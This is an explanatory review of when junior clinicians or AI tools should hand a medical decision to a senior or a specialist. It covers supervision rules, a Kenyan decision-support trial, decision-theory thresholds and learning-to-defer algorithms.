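# When a Junior Clinician or an Algorithm Should Hand a Medical Decision to Someone Else: Structures, Costs and Evidence

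## Who decides first, who is asked, and how a case passes between them

Much medical care begins with a decision by someone other than the most experienced person available. Trainee doctors assess patients at night, practitioners with less training than doctors run clinics, and software now reads some scans and checks some treatment plans. A second opinion adds another judgement to the first, while deferral passes the decision itself to another person or to an algorithm. Either can catch an error, but it takes up someone's time. Hospitals, clinics and screening programmes arrange second opinions and deferral differently, and the arrangement largely determines which errors a second opinion can catch.

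In an invented but ordinary case, a first-year doctor is covering several wards alone at three in the morning. A nurse rings, worried about a 70-year-old woman with pneumonia whose breathing rate has risen from 18 to 24 breaths a minute since midnight. The doctor finds that her blood pressure is normal and her oxygen level is slightly lower, and she says she feels much the same. The pneumonia may be running its usual course, or she may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The doctor can take blood, order an X-ray and come back in an hour, or telephone the senior doctor on call, who is asleep at home.

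*Learning Out of Hours* (Thomas, 2026), a review of the literature on evening, night and weekend work, describes the same order, in which the junior first assesses the problem and forms an initial response, then decides whether it needs senior input. Unless someone else raises a concern, the senior therefore hears only about the patients the junior chooses to mention, and only in the junior's words.

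### Levels of supervision

In the United States the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education, which accredits training programmes for residents (trainee doctors), sets the general rules. Under the ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026), in force since July 2026, supervision has three levels:

- **Direct supervision:** the senior is physically present for the key parts of the encounter, or follows it live over a telecommunication link if the specialty's committee allows that.
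- **Indirect supervision:** the senior is neither present nor watching, but is immediately available for guidance and can step in to supervise directly.
- **Oversight:** the senior reviews the care after the resident has delivered it, and gives feedback.

First-year residents must start under direct supervision. After that, the level of supervision should depend on the resident's training and ability and on how complex and acute the patient's illness is.

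The doctor treating the breathless woman is working under indirect supervision, which protects the patient only if the doctor or the supervisor contacts the other. A senior at the bedside would notice the breathing rate without being told, but one who reviews the notes in the morning would notice it only after the night's decision had taken effect.

The ACGME requires each training programme to set its own guidelines on when residents must contact the supervising doctor. Each resident must also know the limits of their own authority. The ACGME's proposed revision of the *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026), a draft for July 2028, keeps the three levels of supervision and would require every programme to maintain its own supervision policy, which would have to define how and when residents report a patient's complexity, acuity and changes in status.

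Local lists vary in how much they leave to the resident, and they remove discretion only where their entries are things that anyone on the ward can observe. The University of Missouri School of Medicine's *Supervision Policy* requires residents to notify the attending (the senior doctor responsible for the patient) of any significant change in the patient's condition, such as admission to hospital, transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest. Stony Brook Medicine's *Communication Between Residents/Fellows and Attending Physicians* (2024) requires them to call when a patient meets the criteria for summoning the hospital's rapid-response team, and one criterion is that a staff member is worried about the patient. The nurse's worry would therefore be enough to require a call at Stony Brook, but at Missouri the junior doctor whose judgement is in question would have to decide whether a rise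 from 18 breaths a minute to 24 is "significant".

Some rules require the senior to attend in person as well as give advice. *Consultant presence in the maternity unit* (Buchanan, 2026), a guideline for NHS Lanarkshire in Scotland, lists emergencies for which the on-call consultant obstetrician should come in, however experienced the trainee is. They include eclampsia (seizures linked to high blood pressure in pregnancy) and the collapse of the mother. The consultant should therefore come even when a capable trainee has no doubts about handling the case.

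In the United Kingdom, the General Medical Council (GMC), the doctors' regulator, makes the organisations that train doctors responsible for their supervision. The GMC's *Promoting excellence* requires every learner to have an experienced supervisor at all times "who can advise or attend as needed", with a level of supervision that fits the learner's competence, confidence and experience. Foundation doctors, in their first two years after medical school, must also have a suitably qualified senior colleague on site at all times, so a first-year doctor should have someone in the building to ask before waking anyone at home. For trainees in general practice, the RCGP's *Promoting Excellence for General Practice* (2022) adds that the trainer must be on site in the earlier stages. Later, the trainee must still be able to reach the trainer or another qualified person in the practice during every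 consultation.

Small towns often cannot provide a senior clinician on site. One alternative in rural Australia is blended supervision, in which local staff give face-to-face support and an accredited supervisor elsewhere helps by telephone or video. Martin, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2022), in *Title-blended supervision models for post-graduate rural generalist medical training in Australia*, interviewed 15 people who had supervised trainees this way or organised such training. The interviewees wanted everyone to agree beforehand on how to get urgent help, with a fallback if the first contact failed. They also wanted the distant supervisor to know the town, and one remarked that suggesting a CT scan is no use where there is no scanner. They thought the model riskier for procedural work such as surgery or obstetrics, where telephone advice cannot replace a second pair of hands.

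Access to a senior does not guarantee that juniors use it. About 52,000 doctors in training completed the GMC's *The national training survey 2026* (2026). Of these, 87% rated their clinical supervision good or very good, but only 79% said they never felt apprehensive or hesitant about escalating a patient to the supervising clinician. In interviews, junior clinicians have described why they hesitate.

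### Four arrangements

Whether a junior doctor phones a senior depends mostly on the junior's doubt. A junior who is wrong but confident has no reason to call, unless the case involves an event on a list that requires it. Software and fixed rules can also start the handover.

An algorithm can make the first decision in place of a junior. Suppose software reads the woman's X-ray. If its estimate is clear enough, it issues the report, and if not, it passes the image to a radiologist. The designers choose how clear the estimate must be, and that choice largely determines the deferral rate, the share of cases passed on. This arrangement has the same weakness as the telephone call, because when the estimate is clear but wrong, no clinician sees the mistake.

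With a prompt to reconsider, the clinician decides first and software interrupts afterwards. For example, a doctor records a plan to continue the same antibiotics and check the patient again at six o'clock. The software compares the plan with the recorded breathing rate and shows a warning, and the doctor may change the plan or dismiss the warning. Because the prompt does not depend on the doctor feeling unsure, it can flag mistakes that the doctor is confident about, but it also interrupts doctors who were right.

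A routing rule is set before any patient arrives. In breast screening, for example, a programme may send every mammogram to two readers. It may instead use a software risk score to send low-scoring mammograms to one reader and the rest to two, or to leave the lowest-scoring ones without a human reader. When two readers disagree, many programmes use arbitration, in which further readers, often more senior, review the case. Stony Brook's list of events is also a simple routing rule, because a case goes to the attending if a nurse is worried, whatever the resident thinks.

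| Arrangement | What starts the handover | Who judges first | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The junior asks a senior | The junior's own doubt, or an event on a mandatory list | The junior | The senior, if the junior calls |
| An algorithm decides or defers | The algorithm, when its estimate is not clear enough | The algorithm | The algorithm for the cases it keeps, a clinician for the others |
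| A prompt to reconsider | Software, after the clinician has recorded a decision | The clinician | The same clinician |
| A routing rule | The organisation, through a rule fixed in advance | A reader, or software where the rule assigns no reader | The reader or readers, arbitration if they disagree, or software |

The categories overlap. A mandatory list of events is a routing rule that the junior carries out by telephoning. A screening programme that sends some mammograms to no reader lets the software decide those cases, so its routing rule is also an algorithm that decides or defers. Whether a rule goes that far matters a good deal for safety, because a mammogram moved from two readers to one loses a check but is still read by a person, while one sent to no reader gets no human judgement at all.

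### Clinical officers in Kenya

Some of the most direct evidence on prompts comes from clinicians who are not trainees. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a trial with 103 clinical officers at 16 primary care facilities in and around Nairobi. Half of them used AI Consult, a language-model tool in the electronic record. Clinical officers are qualified practitioners with a three-year diploma in clinical medicine. They deliver much of Kenya's primary care because doctors are scarce. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Clinical officers often face complex decisions with no senior to consult.

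Like the first-year doctor in the night case, a clinical officer has less training than the specialist who would ideally see the patient, but has to act anyway. A resident, though, is an apprentice. A named senior is responsible for the resident's patients, and the resident is meant to become more independent until supervision ends. Clinical officers have already qualified, and for many of them, working without a senior is a permanent part of the job.

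The difference affects how well the Kenyan evidence applies to a teaching hospital. A resident without a software prompt can telephone someone who knows more, but many clinical officers have only their own judgement, so a prompt has more room to help them. A benefit in Nairobi might be smaller where a good senior already answers the telephone. The trial compared officers with and without software but had no group who could ring a senior instead, so it cannot establish whether software or a senior colleague helps more.

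Such clinics clearly need better decisions. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system but did not receive good enough care.

### How studies measure the effect

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a reader or test correctly identifies. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the reader or test correctly clears. The recall rate, a term from screening, is the share of all those screened whom the programme calls back for further tests. (Papers on machine learning use "recall" on its own as another name for sensitivity, which is a different quantity.)

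Suppose 1,000 women have mammograms and 10 of them have cancer. A reader recalls 48 women, of whom 8 have cancer. Sensitivity is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Of the 990 women without cancer, 950 are not recalled, so specificity is 96%. The recall rate is 4.8%. A second reader finds one of the two missed cancers and flags 20 more healthy women. If the programme recalls everyone whom either reader flags, sensitivity rises to 90%, specificity falls to about 94% and the recall rate rises to 6.9%. If it recalls only the women whom both readers flag, it detects no more cancers than the first reader alone and may miss some that the first reader flagged. Arbitration aims to detect the ninth cancer without recalling all 20 of the additional healthy women.

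Trials often compare two groups using an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not, and the odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's. A value of 1 means no difference. For rare events the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two risks, but for common events it is further from 1 and makes an effect look larger than it is.

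In the Kenyan data, treatment failed for 102 patients in the software group and did not fail for 4,591; the numbers in the comparison group were 94 and 4,560. The raw odds ratio is about 1.08, slightly against the software. After adjusting for differences between facilities and between clinical officers, Agweyu and colleagues report a ratio of 0.77, which favours the software. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the software group and 401 to the comparison group, while another contributed 90 and 585. If some clinics see sicker patients, the raw totals mix the effect of the clinic with the effect of the software. Adjusting for this is right, but the result deserves more caution because adjustment changed its direction.

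A 95% confidence interval shows how precise such an estimate is. If researchers repeated a trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The interval for the adjusted ratio of 0.77 runs from 0.55 to 1.08. Because it includes 1, the trial did not establish that the software reduced treatment failure, but it did not rule out a substantial reduction in the odds, since the interval extends down to 0.55.

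Researchers use non-inferiority trials to show only that a new arrangement is not appreciably worse than the old one, usually because it is cheaper or saves readers' time. They fix a margin beforehand, the largest loss they would accept, and the new arrangement passes if the whole confidence interval stays on the safe side of it. An interval ending at an odds ratio of 1.08 would pass with a margin of 1.20 but fail with a margin of 1.05. Merely finding no significant difference is much weaker evidence, because a small trial with a wide interval will often miss a real difference.

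A process measure records what clinicians did, such as whether they ordered a test or wrote a suitable plan, and a patient outcome records what happened to the patient. Process measures can improve without a clear change in patient outcomes. In the Kenyan trial, expert reviewers more often judged the recorded treatment plan appropriate when the clinical officer had the software (odds ratio 1.71, interval 1.25 to 2.34), but treatment failure did not differ significantly. One possible reason is that a better plan did not always lead to better treatment. Another is that about 98% of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure, which left little room for improvement and made any improvement hard to detect.

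## Decision theory: when a second opinion is worth its cost

When most first decisions turn out well, as in the Kenyan trial, a second opinion can correct only a few mistakes but could make many sound decisions worse. Decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, gives a rule for weighing the corrections against this harm and the burden of asking.

### The rule for one case

Let *e* be the chance that the first decision is wrong. The second opinion corrects a share *f* of wrong decisions and changes a share *b* of right ones to wrong. A wrong decision loses *L* units, and asking for a second opinion loses *c* units.

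Without a second opinion, the expected loss is e·L. With one, the final decision may be wrong because a first error survived, which has probability e·(1 − f), or because the second opinion spoiled a right decision, which has probability (1 − e)·b. Subtracting the new expected loss from the old one gives the gain from asking. A clinician should ask when the gain exceeds the cost:

[e·f − (1 − e)·b]·L > c

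Suppose a second opinion corrects 60% of wrong decisions (f = 0.60) and makes 2% of right ones wrong (b = 0.02), and each wrong decision causes a loss of 100 units (L = 100). A junior who is wrong in 12% of such cases makes 120 wrong decisions in 1,000. Second opinions correct 72 of them and make about 18 of the 880 right ones wrong, a gain of 5.44 units per case before subtracting c, the cost of asking. A junior who is wrong in 3% of cases makes 30 wrong decisions in 1,000. Second opinions correct 18 of them but make about 19 of the 970 right ones wrong, so asking loses 0.14 units per case even if c is zero. The break-even error rate is (b + c/L)/(f + b), which is about 3.2% if c is zero and 6.5% if c is 2 units.

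The error rate in this rule, e, is the doctor's chance of being wrong about the particular case, not their average across all cases. A first-year doctor who is right 97% of the time overall may still be wrong about one in five patients whose breathing rate has risen since midnight, and those are the patients to call about. But the junior has to estimate e, and overconfidence makes the estimate too low, which is one reason to have lists of events that require a call.

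Using one value of L assumes that the errors a second opinion removes are as bad as those it introduces, which is often untrue. If each missed case of sepsis it catches avoids a loss of 100 units, and each mistake it introduces only causes unneeded antibiotics, a loss of 10 units, then asking at an error rate of 3% gains 1.6 units instead of losing 0.14.

Real values of f and b can be much less favourable than those above. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians classified disease of the voice box before and after seeing an AI model's answer. When the clinician was wrong and the model right, clinicians adopted the model's answer in 94 of 240 assessments. When the clinician was right and the model wrong, they switched to its answer in 24 of 102. Including a few other changes of mind implied by the study's accuracy figures, f was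 about 24% and b about 10%, which gives a break-even error rate near 30%. The clinicians were wrong half the time at first, so the advice still raised their accuracy from about 50% to 57%. With the same f and b, it would lower the accuracy of clinicians who are wrong one time in five.

### Errors that both opinions share

A second opinion can correct a mistake only if the adviser does not make the same one. Suppose a junior and an adviser are each wrong in 120 of 1,000 cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in about 14 cases, and the adviser can correct the junior's other 106 errors. If both are wrong in 110 cases, the adviser can correct only 10. This adviser also rarely spoils a right decision, because the two nearly always agree, so the second opinion does little good or harm but still incurs the cost c.

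Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals measure how often a clinician and a language model are wrong on the same cases before they adopt the model as a second reader. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model in 60, and both in 15. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7, so the overlap is about twice what chance would produce. The model is still right on 80 of the clinician's 95 errors, or 84%, compared with 92.5% if the errors were independent. Which cases the shared errors occur in matters more than how many there are, and Amoei and colleagues want a tighter limit for cases that could cause serious harm.

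Measuring the overlap between a pair's errors takes a great many cases. Amoei and colleagues calculate that if an audit allows at most 1.2 times the overlap expected by chance, a pair with truly independent errors would pass only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000.

Errors coincide partly because some cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 software experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Errors also coincide because the first opinion influences the second. In a trial cited by Amoei and colleagues, a language model listed every diagnosis the clinician listed in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, but in 3% when it answered first. The same risk arises when a junior phones a senior at night. A senior who hears "pneumonia, stable"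 starts from the junior's conclusion, but can reach a different one if the junior gives the breathing rates first.

Independent opinions can even make up for a lack of seniority. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) pooled diagnoses that physicians had made separately on structured online cases. Pooled diagnoses from as few as two physicians were more accurate than those of individual physicians, and groups of non-specialists were more accurate than individual specialists. On a ward, though, two doctors seldom work up the same patient without speaking to each other.

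### Opinions that cannot change the action

*Learning to Defer & Uncertainty* (2020), an MIT lecture, cites a study of referred patients in which the final diagnosis matched the referring clinician's in 12% of cases, refined it in 68% and differed from it in 21%. A refined diagnosis may be more accurate and still lead to the same treatment. If every answer the adviser might give leads to the same action, f and b are both zero and asking only loses c.

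The starting point for deciding when to seek a second opinion is the treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which treating is better than not treating. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H the harm of treating one who does not. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the formula for the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H). If B is 80 units and H is 20, the threshold is 20%.

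Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derived two thresholds for a doctor who can order a test before deciding whether to treat. The doctor should test only when the patient's probability of disease falls between them. Below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing.

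A senior's opinion works like such a test, with a sensitivity (Se), a specificity (Sp) and a cost (T). In the form that *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* uses, the thresholds are:

- **Testing threshold:** [(1 − Sp)·H + T] / [(1 − Sp)·H + Se·B]
- **Test-treatment threshold:** [Sp·H − T] / [Sp·H + (1 − Se)·B]

Suppose the senior recognises 80% of sepsis cases, correctly clears 90% of patients without sepsis, and costs 2 units to ask. With the same B and H, asking is worthwhile when the junior puts the chance of sepsis between about 6% and 47%. At 30%, a "no" from the senior lowers the chance to 9%, below the treatment threshold, so the call can change the decision. At 60%, a "no" lowers it only to 25%, and the junior should treat anyway. At 3%, even a "yes" raises it only to just under 20%, which is still below the treatment threshold. The junior should therefore not hold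 back antibiotics from the sickest-looking patient while waiting for advice on whether to give them. A call may still be worthwhile for another decision, such as a move to intensive care, which has its own thresholds.

*Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* illustrates this with two patients in Uganda who may have tuberculosis. One patient's initial probability of disease lies between the thresholds, so the clinician withholds treatment if Xpert, a tuberculosis test, is negative. The other starts above the test-treatment threshold and is treated even if the test is negative.

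Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the classic formula counts some outcomes twice when the disease is itself the event that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot. For those patients, they compare the risk of the event without treatment to a threshold equal to the treatment's harm divided by its relative effectiveness. This threshold is no higher than the classic one. Patients also weigh benefits and harms differently, so two patients with the same probability of disease may reasonably make different choices.

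Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, gave a computer-checked proof of the general result that consulting a person has value only if at least one possible answer would make another action better than the one already planned. They then paired chest X-ray software with five radiologists on 500 images and five conditions, which gave 25 combinations of reader and condition, and looked at the tenth of images on which reader and software disagreed most. When a miss and a false alarm counted as equally bad, 11% of those disagreements had no estimated value for the decision. When a false alarm counted as five times as bad as a miss, 97% had none, although the radiologists' knowledge was the same in both calculations.

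### Acting now or waiting

Many decisions come in stages, and after each stage the clinician can act or wait for more information. In Foo and Chang's *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026), waiting is worthwhile only if the cost of the next stage plus the expected loss after it is less than the expected loss from acting now.

Foo and Chang give an example using measurements of breast cells from 569 patients. The first stage uses the averages of ten measurements, the second adds their variability, and the third, the full review, adds the most abnormal values. Decision loss counts a missed cancer as 5 and a false alarm as 1, averaged over all patients. The expected loss falls from 0.154 at the first stage to 0.142 at the second and 0.086 at the third. Adding the assumed cumulative costs of 0, 0.01 and 0.03 gives totals of 0.154, 0.152 and 0.116, so the full review is best.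 It stays best until its cost reaches about 0.066, a little over twice the assumed figure.

Those costs are illustrative. Foo and Chang use them to represent resources, inconvenience, invasiveness and delay, but did not derive them from a pathologist's working time or the wait for a report. The costs also don't vary with the urgency of the case or include the effect of one patient's fuller review on the next patient in line. The "fuller review" consists of further measurements from the same images rather than a second reader, so the example cannot show how often a second pathologist would correct the first one's mistakes or overturn correct decisions.

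Better prediction did not always justify waiting. In the heart disease example, imaging and invasive tests after an exercise test improved prediction but lowered decision loss by only 0.008, at an assumed extra cost of 0.04. In the diabetes example, the best choice was to act on glucose, body mass index and age alone.

For an urgent patient, delay may be the largest part of c. Suppose the breathless woman loses 3 units for each hour without treatment. If she waits two hours for a senior, she loses 6 units, more than the 5.44 that the opinion gains at an error rate of 12%. If the junior can start treatment and telephone at the same time, most of that loss disappears. c also includes interruptions to the senior's other work, which researchers have measured by timing clinicians.

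### When senior time is limited

The rule for one case assumes that the senior is available. Suppose the senior has time for only three calls tonight, each costing 2 units, and juniors have six cases with expected gains of 9, 7, 5.4, 4, 3 and 1. Five cases pass the single-case rule, but only the first three should go to the senior. The best case turned away would have gained 4 units, so the effective cost of a call is 4 units, twice its direct cost. If some calls take longer than others, cases should be compared by net gain per minute.

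How much a case gains from a second opinion depends on more than its uncertainty. Shah and colleagues allowed a radiologist to review only 10% of the X-rays and compared ways of choosing them. When misses and false alarms were weighted equally, ranking by expected gain added 8.8 correct decisions per 100 images. Choosing the images closest to the software's decision threshold added 7.4, and choosing at random added 3.9. Ranking by expected gain also involves predicting how the reader is likely to respond, as some algorithms that learn when to defer do. When false alarms were weighted five times as heavily as misses, no method helped much, because the reader could rarely change the action. The study used stored images and took the majority vote of the other four readers as the right answer.

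Each call can also delay other callers. In the simplest textbook queue, calls arrive at random and vary in length. If the senior can handle six calls an hour and three arrive, the average time from ringing to the end of the conversation is 20 minutes. If five arrive, it is 60 minutes. At that rate, one more call adds about five hours of waiting in total for other callers, on top of the hour its own caller spends waiting and talking. A junior who considers only their own patient will therefore ring too often on a busy night, even when every call would help the patient it concerns.

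Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, uses an economic model to explain why organisations limit such questions. Workers in the model learn to solve common problems and pass rarer or harder ones to specialised experts, and every question takes expensive expert time. Suppose each junior sees one patient an hour and asks a senior about 20% of them, and each question takes 15 minutes of the senior's time. Each junior then needs an average of 3 minutes of that time an hour, so one senior could in principle support 20 juniors. If the juniors learned to handle half of those questions themselves, the senior could support 40. The practical limit is lower because a senior with no spare time could never clear the queue of questions.

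Garicano's model fits a hospital hierarchy fairly well, except that workers in the model know which problems they cannot solve. A confidently mistaken junior doesn't realize they need help, so making it easier to call a senior would not be enough to prompt a call.

### AI as gatekeeper or as second opinion

AI can save specialists' time by assessing patients first, or check specialists' diagnoses by assessing patients afterwards. *Using AI as Gatekeeper or Second Opinion* (Dai and Singh, 2024) compares the two arrangements mathematically. As a gatekeeper, the AI clears patients it judges healthy and sends the rest to a specialist. As a second opinion, it assesses every patient after the specialist has. In both arrangements, the specialist makes the final decision about the patients they see, and the first diagnosis can act as an anchor, biasing the final judgement towards it.

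In one of their examples, the specialist has a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 95%, and the AI has 97% and 62%. A missed diagnosis costs 150 units and an unnecessary treatment 50. Dai and Singh's formulas then give these expected costs per patient:

| Chance that the patient has the disease | Specialist alone | AI as gatekeeper | AI as second opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
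| 33% | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.5 |
| 50% | 18.5 | 19.5 | 14.8 |

The gatekeeper does better at low risk because most of the patients it clears are healthy, and the specialist would have treated some of them unnecessarily. The second opinion does better at high risk because it can flag patients whom the specialist missed. More generally, Dai and Singh prove that expected losses from missed diagnoses are never higher with a second opinion than with a gatekeeper, and that expected losses from unnecessary treatment are never higher with a gatekeeper than with a second opinion. A gatekeeper can reduce missed diagnoses below the specialist's own rate, but only if the AI is more sensitive than the specialist and the patient's risk is high enough for a positive AI result to influence the decision.

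Their most surprising result, in the middle row, is that the specialist does best without any AI when the patient's risk is between 31% and 35%, although these patients are among the hardest to classify. This happens when a missed diagnosis is much worse than an unnecessary treatment. When the two errors are about equally bad, and accuracy meets certain further conditions, one of the AI roles is always at least as good as using no AI.

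Real clinicians may behave quite differently from what the anchoring formula predicts. At a risk of 33%, it implies that a specialist who sees the AI's alarm first and then finds nothing wrong always overrules the alarm, while one who finds nothing wrong first and then sees the alarm defers to it about 30% of the time. The model also assumes that the AI and the specialist make independent errors. If they tend to make the same mistakes, either arrangement would correct fewer of them.

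Dai and Singh also ran a simulation with records from 210 patients, 47 of whom had glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness. They assumed that specialists detect 60% of cases. When missed diagnoses cost more than false positives, using a highly sensitive AI as a second opinion cut expected costs by 38% to 68% compared with no AI. When the two errors cost the same, using AI as a gatekeeper cut expected costs by 25% to 45%. No clinician used the software in the simulation, and the savings depend on the assumed accuracy.

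The model also assigns no cost to specialist visits, which leaves out the main practical reason for having a gatekeeper. At a risk of 33% in the example above, the AI would spare about 43% of patients a visit. If each visit cost one unit, a fiftieth of the cost of an unnecessary treatment, the gatekeeper would cost less than the specialist alone across the whole range in which Dai and Singh recommend using no AI.

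## Theory of algorithms that learn when to defer

The gatekeeper in Dai and Singh's model refers every patient it does not judge healthy, even when the specialist is no better at that kind of case. Learning to defer takes the specialist's abilities into account. The algorithm uses past cases to learn where its own answers tend to be right and where a clinician's do, then keeps or refers each new case on that basis.

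### The reject option

Learning to defer grew out of the reject option, which Chow analysed in 1957 and 1970. This option lets a classifier, software that assigns each case to a category such as "cancer" or "no cancer", decline to answer in exchange for a fixed penalty. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.15 for declining, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 85% likely to be right.

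A fixed penalty for deferring is the same whoever receives the case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced it with the human's error, which varies from case to case. They give the example of melanomas without pigment, which software may detect poorly and a doctor even more poorly. Suppose the software is right in 60% of such cases and the doctor in 55%. A reject option with a penalty of 0.15 would send them all to the doctor, and more patients would get a wrong diagnosis. A system that learns to defer would leave these cases with the software, even though the software is uncertain about them.

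Madras and colleagues proved that learning to defer reduces to the reject option when the human's loss is the same on every case. They also pointed out that if a doctor's decisions are biased against one group of patients, a less biased model should, for fairness, pass on fewer of that group's cases.

### The loss and the best rule

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, split the system into a classifier, which gives an answer, and a rejector, which decides whether to use that answer or pass the case on. Let r be 0 if the system keeps the case and 1 if it defers. The loss on one case is then:

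(1 − r)·[model wrong] + r·([human wrong] + fee)

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false. The fee is the cost of asking, measured in wrong decisions, so a fee of 0.08 means that 100 requests cost as much as 8 wrong decisions. Averaged over many cases, this loss is lowest when the system follows a simple rule:

Defer when (human's chance of being right − fee) > model's chance of being right

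This is the earlier rule for one case, applied to a second opinion that replaces the first.

Both chances are averages over cases that look the same to the software. The doctor may know more, such as how ill the patient looks. The rejector does not have that information, but it can learn that doctors do well on certain kinds of cases, whatever the reason.

### How the algorithm learns the rule

The algorithm has to estimate these chances from records that contain the case, the correct answer and the human's decision. Minimising the number of errors directly is impractical, because a small change to the model usually leaves that number unchanged, so researchers can't tell which way to adjust the model. Researchers therefore minimise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss.

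Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as one more possible answer. For a question about sepsis, the model scores three options ("sepsis", "no sepsis" and "defer") and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. It acts on the option with the largest share. The training loss for one record is:

−ln(share of the correct answer) − [human right]·ln(share of "defer")

The first term is the usual loss for training a classifier. It applies to every record and shrinks as the correct diagnosis gains share. The second term applies only when the human was right, and it shrinks as "defer" gains share. On those records, both shares come from the same total, so increasing one can reduce the other. When the human was wrong, only the first term remains, so training moves share away from deferral and towards the correct diagnosis.

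Suppose the shares are 0.5 for sepsis, 0.2 for no sepsis and 0.3 for deferral, and the patient has sepsis. If the human missed it, the loss is −ln(0.5), or 0.69. If the human recognised it, the loss also includes −ln(0.3), or 1.20, which brings the total to about 1.90. The model can reduce this added term by giving deferral a larger share.

Suppose that 80% of a large group of similar patients have sepsis and the human is right about 90% of the group. The average loss is lowest when the shares for sepsis, no sepsis and deferral are in the proportions 0.8 to 0.2 to 0.9, which gives 42%, 11% and 47%. Deferral has the largest share, so the system defers, as the best rule requires. Mozannar and Sontag proved that minimising the average loss leads to the best rule for any number of diagnoses, a property called consistency. A more general form of their loss includes fees. It weights each option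 by how much less it cost than the most expensive option on that record.

They also multiply the first term by an adjustable weight, α, for records where the human was right. Setting α below 1 makes the model concentrate on cases the human gets wrong.

Training the classifier and rejector together can matter a great deal when the classifier is simple. In an example from Mozannar and Sontag, patients fall into two groups, and the expert is always right about the larger one. The classifier can separate sick from healthy only with a straight line. If it is trained alone, that line has to serve both groups and probably suits neither. Joint training allows the system to defer the larger group to the expert and fit the line to the smaller group.

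Consistency is a weaker guarantee than it may seem, because it assumes that the model can represent any pattern, while real models come from a limited family. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) reports that later work showed that minimising this loss can fail to find an error-free combination of classifier and rejector even when the family contains one. Newer losses fix this problem for a single expert, and Mao and colleagues extended the fix to several experts.

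### When the model is already fixed

A hospital that buys X-ray software usually cannot retrain it. *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral* (2024) gives this as the practical reason for a two-stage method, in which developers train the model first and then train a separate rejector to decide when to defer. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) state that the best rule for this case is to defer when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the fee for deferring.

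The rule is unchanged, but the model can no longer specialise in the cases the human finds hard. In the two-group example, the rejector would have to use a line that fits neither group.

Soen and colleagues cite evidence that shortcuts such as deferring whenever the model's own confidence is low can fail when experts specialise, or when new cases differ from those in the training data. Their method gives each case a score that reflects how well both the model and the expert do on similar cases. A hospital could change the deferral rate by moving the cut-off score, without retraining the rejector.

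### Several people to ask

With several possible decision-makers, the system subtracts each one's fee from their chance of being right and picks the highest result. For one patient, the figures might be:

| Who decides | Chance of being right | Fee | Chance minus fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Junior | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| Senior | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

The case goes to the senior. Over 1,000 such cases, the model would make 200 errors, while the senior would make 70 and incur fees equivalent to another 80. If the fee rises to 0.15, perhaps on a busy night, the senior's accuracy minus the fee falls to 0.78 and the model keeps the case. The decision switches when the fee passes 0.13, the difference between the senior's accuracy and the model's.

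The system would not choose the junior in this case even if the junior had no fee, but it could in another. If the model's chance of being right were 0.70, the junior's 0.78 and the senior's 0.82, then subtracting the original fees would give 0.70, 0.77 and 0.74. The system would choose the junior, although the senior is more accurate.

Learning a deferral rule from data is harder with several experts than with one. When the classifier and rejector are trained together, Mao and colleagues' fix works under the mild condition that multiplying a model's scores by a constant gives another model in the same family. But with two or more experts, their proof does not cover the logarithmic loss that Mozannar and Sontag used.

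### Choosing what the expert sees

A junior with a good test result may do better than a senior without one. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets the system choose both the expert and one extra source of information for that expert, each with its own fee. For every expert, the system finds the source with the lowest expected cost, counting "no advice" as a free option, and then compares the experts.

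Suppose a scan costs 0.02 and would raise the junior's chance of being right from 0.78 to 0.90. After both fees, the junior's result is 0.87, which beats the senior's 0.85. The same scan might add little for a senior who would have reached the diagnosis anyway. The system has to choose before the scan is done, so it must base the choice on the expected improvement.

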